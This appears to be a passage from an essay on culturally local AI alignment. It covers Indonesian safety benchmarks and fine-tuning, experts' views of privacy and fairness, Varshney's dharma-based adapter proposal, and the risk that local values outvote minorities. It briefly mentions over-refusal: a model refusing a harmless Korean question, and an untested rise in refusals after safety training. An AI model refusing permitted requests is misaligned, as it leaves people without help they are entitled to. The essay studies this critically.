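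The best evidence for local data comes from Indonesia. For *IndoSafety*, Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) wrote or adapted 2,514 risky prompts in formal Indonesian. Native speakers checked all the prompts, which covered general dangers as well as local ones, such as ethnic stereotypes and insults to particular religions. The researchers then put 500 of the prompts into colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau and tested ten models, all of which are now old.

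Models built for the region were often less safe than American ones. SahabatAI, an Indonesian model, gave unsafe answers to 13.6 per cent of the prompts in formal Indonesian and 34.8 per cent in Sundanese. GPT-4o's figures were 9.2 and 11.6 per cent, though its figure for Minangkabau was 19.2 per cent.

Azmi and colleagues then trained the least safe model, Sailor2, on safe answers to the 2,014 prompts they had not used in the five-language test. All these examples were in formal Indonesian, yet the model improved in every variety they tested.

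| Language variety | Unsafe answers before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Formal Indonesian | 40.2% | 7.0% |
| Colloquial Indonesian | 32.8% | 5.8% |
| Javanese | 39.2% | 9.0% |
| Sundanese | 35.6% | 9.0% |

In formal Indonesian, the model's unsafe answers about the local dangers fell from 57 to 11, while its scores on general tests of Indonesian knowledge hardly changed.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the training and test prompts came from the same collection, and GPT-4o both wrote the safe answers and graded the results. Azmi and colleagues also did not test whether the retrained model had started to refuse harmless questions. Even so, a drop from 40 to 7 per cent is too large to dismiss, and a university could afford this kind of training.

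Training in one language doesn't always help in another. Banerjee and colleagues report that when researchers corrected a model's facts in English, the corrections often failed to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Safety training did carry over well from Indonesian to Javanese and Sundanese, possibly because both are related to Indonesian and share much of its vocabulary.

Banerjee and colleagues also describe a dataset of preferences from raters in 11 cultures, who each judged answers about their own society. Training on these judgements substantially reduced answers that local people found insulting or harmful, including some that standard tests for toxic language had missed. But such data are expensive, and according to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, developers who work on safety in languages other than English tend to rely on translated data and smaller groups of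 raters.

### Do experts mean the same thing by privacy and fairness?

Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation* (a different paper from the study of Indian bias tests with the same title), interviewed 14 AI experts in ten countries about the risks they saw and what common ethical terms meant to them. The experts described four patterns of risk:

- companies collect data and cultural knowledge without meaningful consent;
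- communities lose control over technology designed elsewhere;
- data workers do harmful jobs for low pay;
- AI leaves out local languages, accents and knowledge.

The experts accepted the usual values but often interpreted them differently than developers do. Many treated privacy as something families or communities share, as in the Ubuntu approach to a borrower's contact list.

The experts saw transparency as a way to hold someone accountable. One described farmers who became reluctant to share data because nobody could explain how an AI system predicted rain. Publishing the system's code would not have helped them. When discussing fairness, the experts emphasised access and representation, and one said a system could not be fair if people could not access it.

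These readings are closer to the international guidelines than Oguine and colleagues suggest, since Jobin and colleagues had already counted access and inclusion under fairness. The experts' complaint seems to apply more strongly to what developers build, since most technical fairness tests compare outcomes only among people already in the data.

The interviews are also weak evidence about whole cultures. Two of the experts work in New Zealand, one in the United States and one in France. None works in India, Indonesia or South America. The researchers asked each expert to define the terms "based on your cultural context", which invites them to look for differences. The clearest statement that privacy belongs to the group is about Māori families, but the paper credits it to a participant in Bangladesh. This is probably a labelling error, which makes it hard to tell how many countries the finding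 comes from.

### Varshney's proposal for decolonial alignment

Varshney, a computer scientist at IBM and an American Hindu, objects to companies choosing one set of values for everybody. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, harmless and honest, and Varshney asks to whom a model should be helpful or harmless. A business that builds on a closed model has to accept the model developer's answer. Varshney also thinks developers start from Western moral philosophy, which looks for universal rules, and overlook values people teach through stories, dance or ritual.

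The proposed alternative comes from Hindu thought, which distinguishes two kinds of duty. *Sādhāraṇa-dharma* covers the duties everyone has, such as telling the truth and not harming living things. *Viśeṣa-dharma* covers those that depend on a person's situation, including their relationships, skills and position. For example, a soldier who believes in not harming others may still kill an enemy in battle, and a doctor who believes in honesty may lie to protect a patient from shock.

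A chatbot that followed *viśeṣa-dharma* would ask the woman with the job offer about her family before advising her, whatever her nationality, rather than give one answer for each culture. She might have different duties if she were an only child with sick parents than if she had five siblings living nearby.

Varshney sets four requirements for decolonial alignment. Developers should release models that others can retrain. Values should come from the communities that will use the model, and it should be possible to express those values in forms other than commands. Those communities should also be able to afford the whole process.

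To keep costs down, Varshney recommends low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Azmi and colleagues also used. A language model contains large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Retraining one with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns means adjusting about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many as the original matrix. Communities could store these small additions, called adapters, in a public library. A controller program would choose one or more adapters for each request and learn from feedback which worked best in which situations.

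Parts of this system already exist. Jacaranda Health, a charity in East Africa, further trained an open model on 322 million tokens (pieces of words) of Swahili and taught it to answer questions about health and farming. But Varshney had not yet built the full system and knew of no language model with such a controller.

The controller needs a description of the user's beliefs, relationships and circumstances, which people might want to keep private. It could also be wrong about the user. For example, it might give a lapsed Hindu in Chennai religious advice because most of their neighbours would want it.

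The contrast with Western ethics is also exaggerated. Varshney concedes that some Western philosophers, such as Bernard Williams, reject universal theories. Western doctors, lawyers and soldiers have special duties too, and a chatbot can already take a user's profession into account.

Varshney also cites a 2023 argument that open models, whose safeguards users can remove, add negligible danger. This claim was easier to believe before AI agents became good at reproducing software flaws.

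### Could local values justify harm to minorities?

The most serious objection to local alignment is that a community's values may be unjust to some of its own members. For example, a village of 90 people from higher castes and 10 Dalits might train an adapter to advise landlords. If all 90 prefer an answer that lets a landlord turn away Dalit tenants, and all 10 prefer one that forbids it, the reward model scores the first answer about 2.2 above the second. The Dalits are then outvoted within their village, just as a minority can be outvoted when a model is trained on preferences from around the world.

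The objection is especially awkward for *viśeṣa-dharma* because of caste. Varshney says particular duties can depend on a person's "station", and people have long used the same idea to tell Dalits to accept their station. Varshney acknowledges critics who think talk of a tolerant, pluralist Hinduism ignores the oppression of Dalits, indigenous peoples and women. Hindu nationalists have also borrowed decolonial arguments to justify vigilante violence and laws against Muslims.

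Varshney's reply draws on the writer Siddhartha, who argues that people today can separate Hinduism from caste and gender hierarchy and keep its compassionate and pluralist side. Hindu tradition also includes fierce internal argument, such as Ambedkar's critical readings of its scriptures. On this view, a community's values include those of its dissenters, and nobody should assume that the powerful speak for everyone in it.

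This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Hindu ethics must support caste, but it doesn't settle what the adapter in the village should do. The common duty not to harm others may not rule out the landlords' answer, because Varshney's own examples allow a person's situation to override common duties, and a landlord could claim that his does too.

Varshney also considers the objection that too little moral absolutism would leave AI with no notion of right and wrong, and replies that challenging such "paternalistic arguments" is part of decolonising AI. That may be a fair response to a company in California that wants to protect Indians from themselves, but it is much less convincing when a Dalit tenant wants protection from a landlord.

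Several models from American companies rate Dalits lower as marriage partners, so universal rules have not protected them very well. A rule against caste discrimination can also come from India itself, since the country's constitution, which the AMBEDKAR system already draws on, abolished untouchability.

One compromise is to let communities choose among answers that every group can at least tolerate. Suppose the villagers give each of three possible answers a score out of 10.

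| Answer to the landlord | Average score from the 90 | Average score from the 10 | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| You may refuse Dalit tenants | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| You must not, and you should be ashamed | 2 | 9 | 2.7 |
| You must not; here is how to choose tenants fairly | 6 | 8 | 6.2 |

Maximising the overall average selects the first answer. If every group must rate an answer at least 5, only the third passes. But someone has to choose that minimum and decide which groups count. Dalit women might reject an answer that Dalits as a whole accept, and a group that nobody thought to list would have no protection. A minimum also gives every group a veto, so the third answer would fail if landlords rated it 4.

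### Which disagreements can more data settle?

More data can correct ignorance and reduce sampling error. If 90 of 100 raters prefer X, the true share in the population they represent is probably between about 84 and 96 per cent. If 9,000 of 10,000 do, the range narrows to less than one point either side of 90, but the other 10 per cent still disagree. If they misread the question or know a local fact that the others don't, clarifying the question or sharing the fact may change the result. If everyone understands the question and the split remains, the developer has to decide whose view should count.

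Most real cases contain some of each problem, as these examples show.

| Case | What better data could fix | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| A model refuses a harmless question in Korean | It has seen too few harmless Korean questions | How much risk to accept in exchange for fewer refusals |
| A platform removes a Ghanaian post as nudity | Its filter doesn't recognise local dress | Whether the company's rules or Ghana's should apply |
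| A Javanese user asks about spirits | The model misdescribes Javanese beliefs | Whether it should add that science has not confirmed them |
| A Papuan asks whether Papua should be independent | The model gets the region's history wrong | Whether to refuse, describe both sides or help argue for independence |

The last two show that local researchers cannot speak for everyone in their country. Azmi and colleagues expect models to refuse to support separatism, which would suit the Indonesian government better than it would suit a Papuan who wants to argue peacefully for independence. They also say a model should never present supernatural claims as scientifically proven. Many scientists anywhere would agree, but some followers of Javanese spiritual traditions might see this as another case of outsiders putting their own knowledge above that of the tradition.

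AI developers accept that context matters, at least when they assess danger. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, says the same answer can be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. A company could agree and hire local experts to describe each setting, but still make every decision itself.

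Oguine and colleagues describe a similar practice as "participatory extraction", in which companies consult communities and use what they learn to improve a product, but give the communities no power to reject it. They suggest that local councils could challenge a system's decisions. Such councils could also outvote minorities, as the village did. Oguine and colleagues leave open how to balance local interpretations with human rights.
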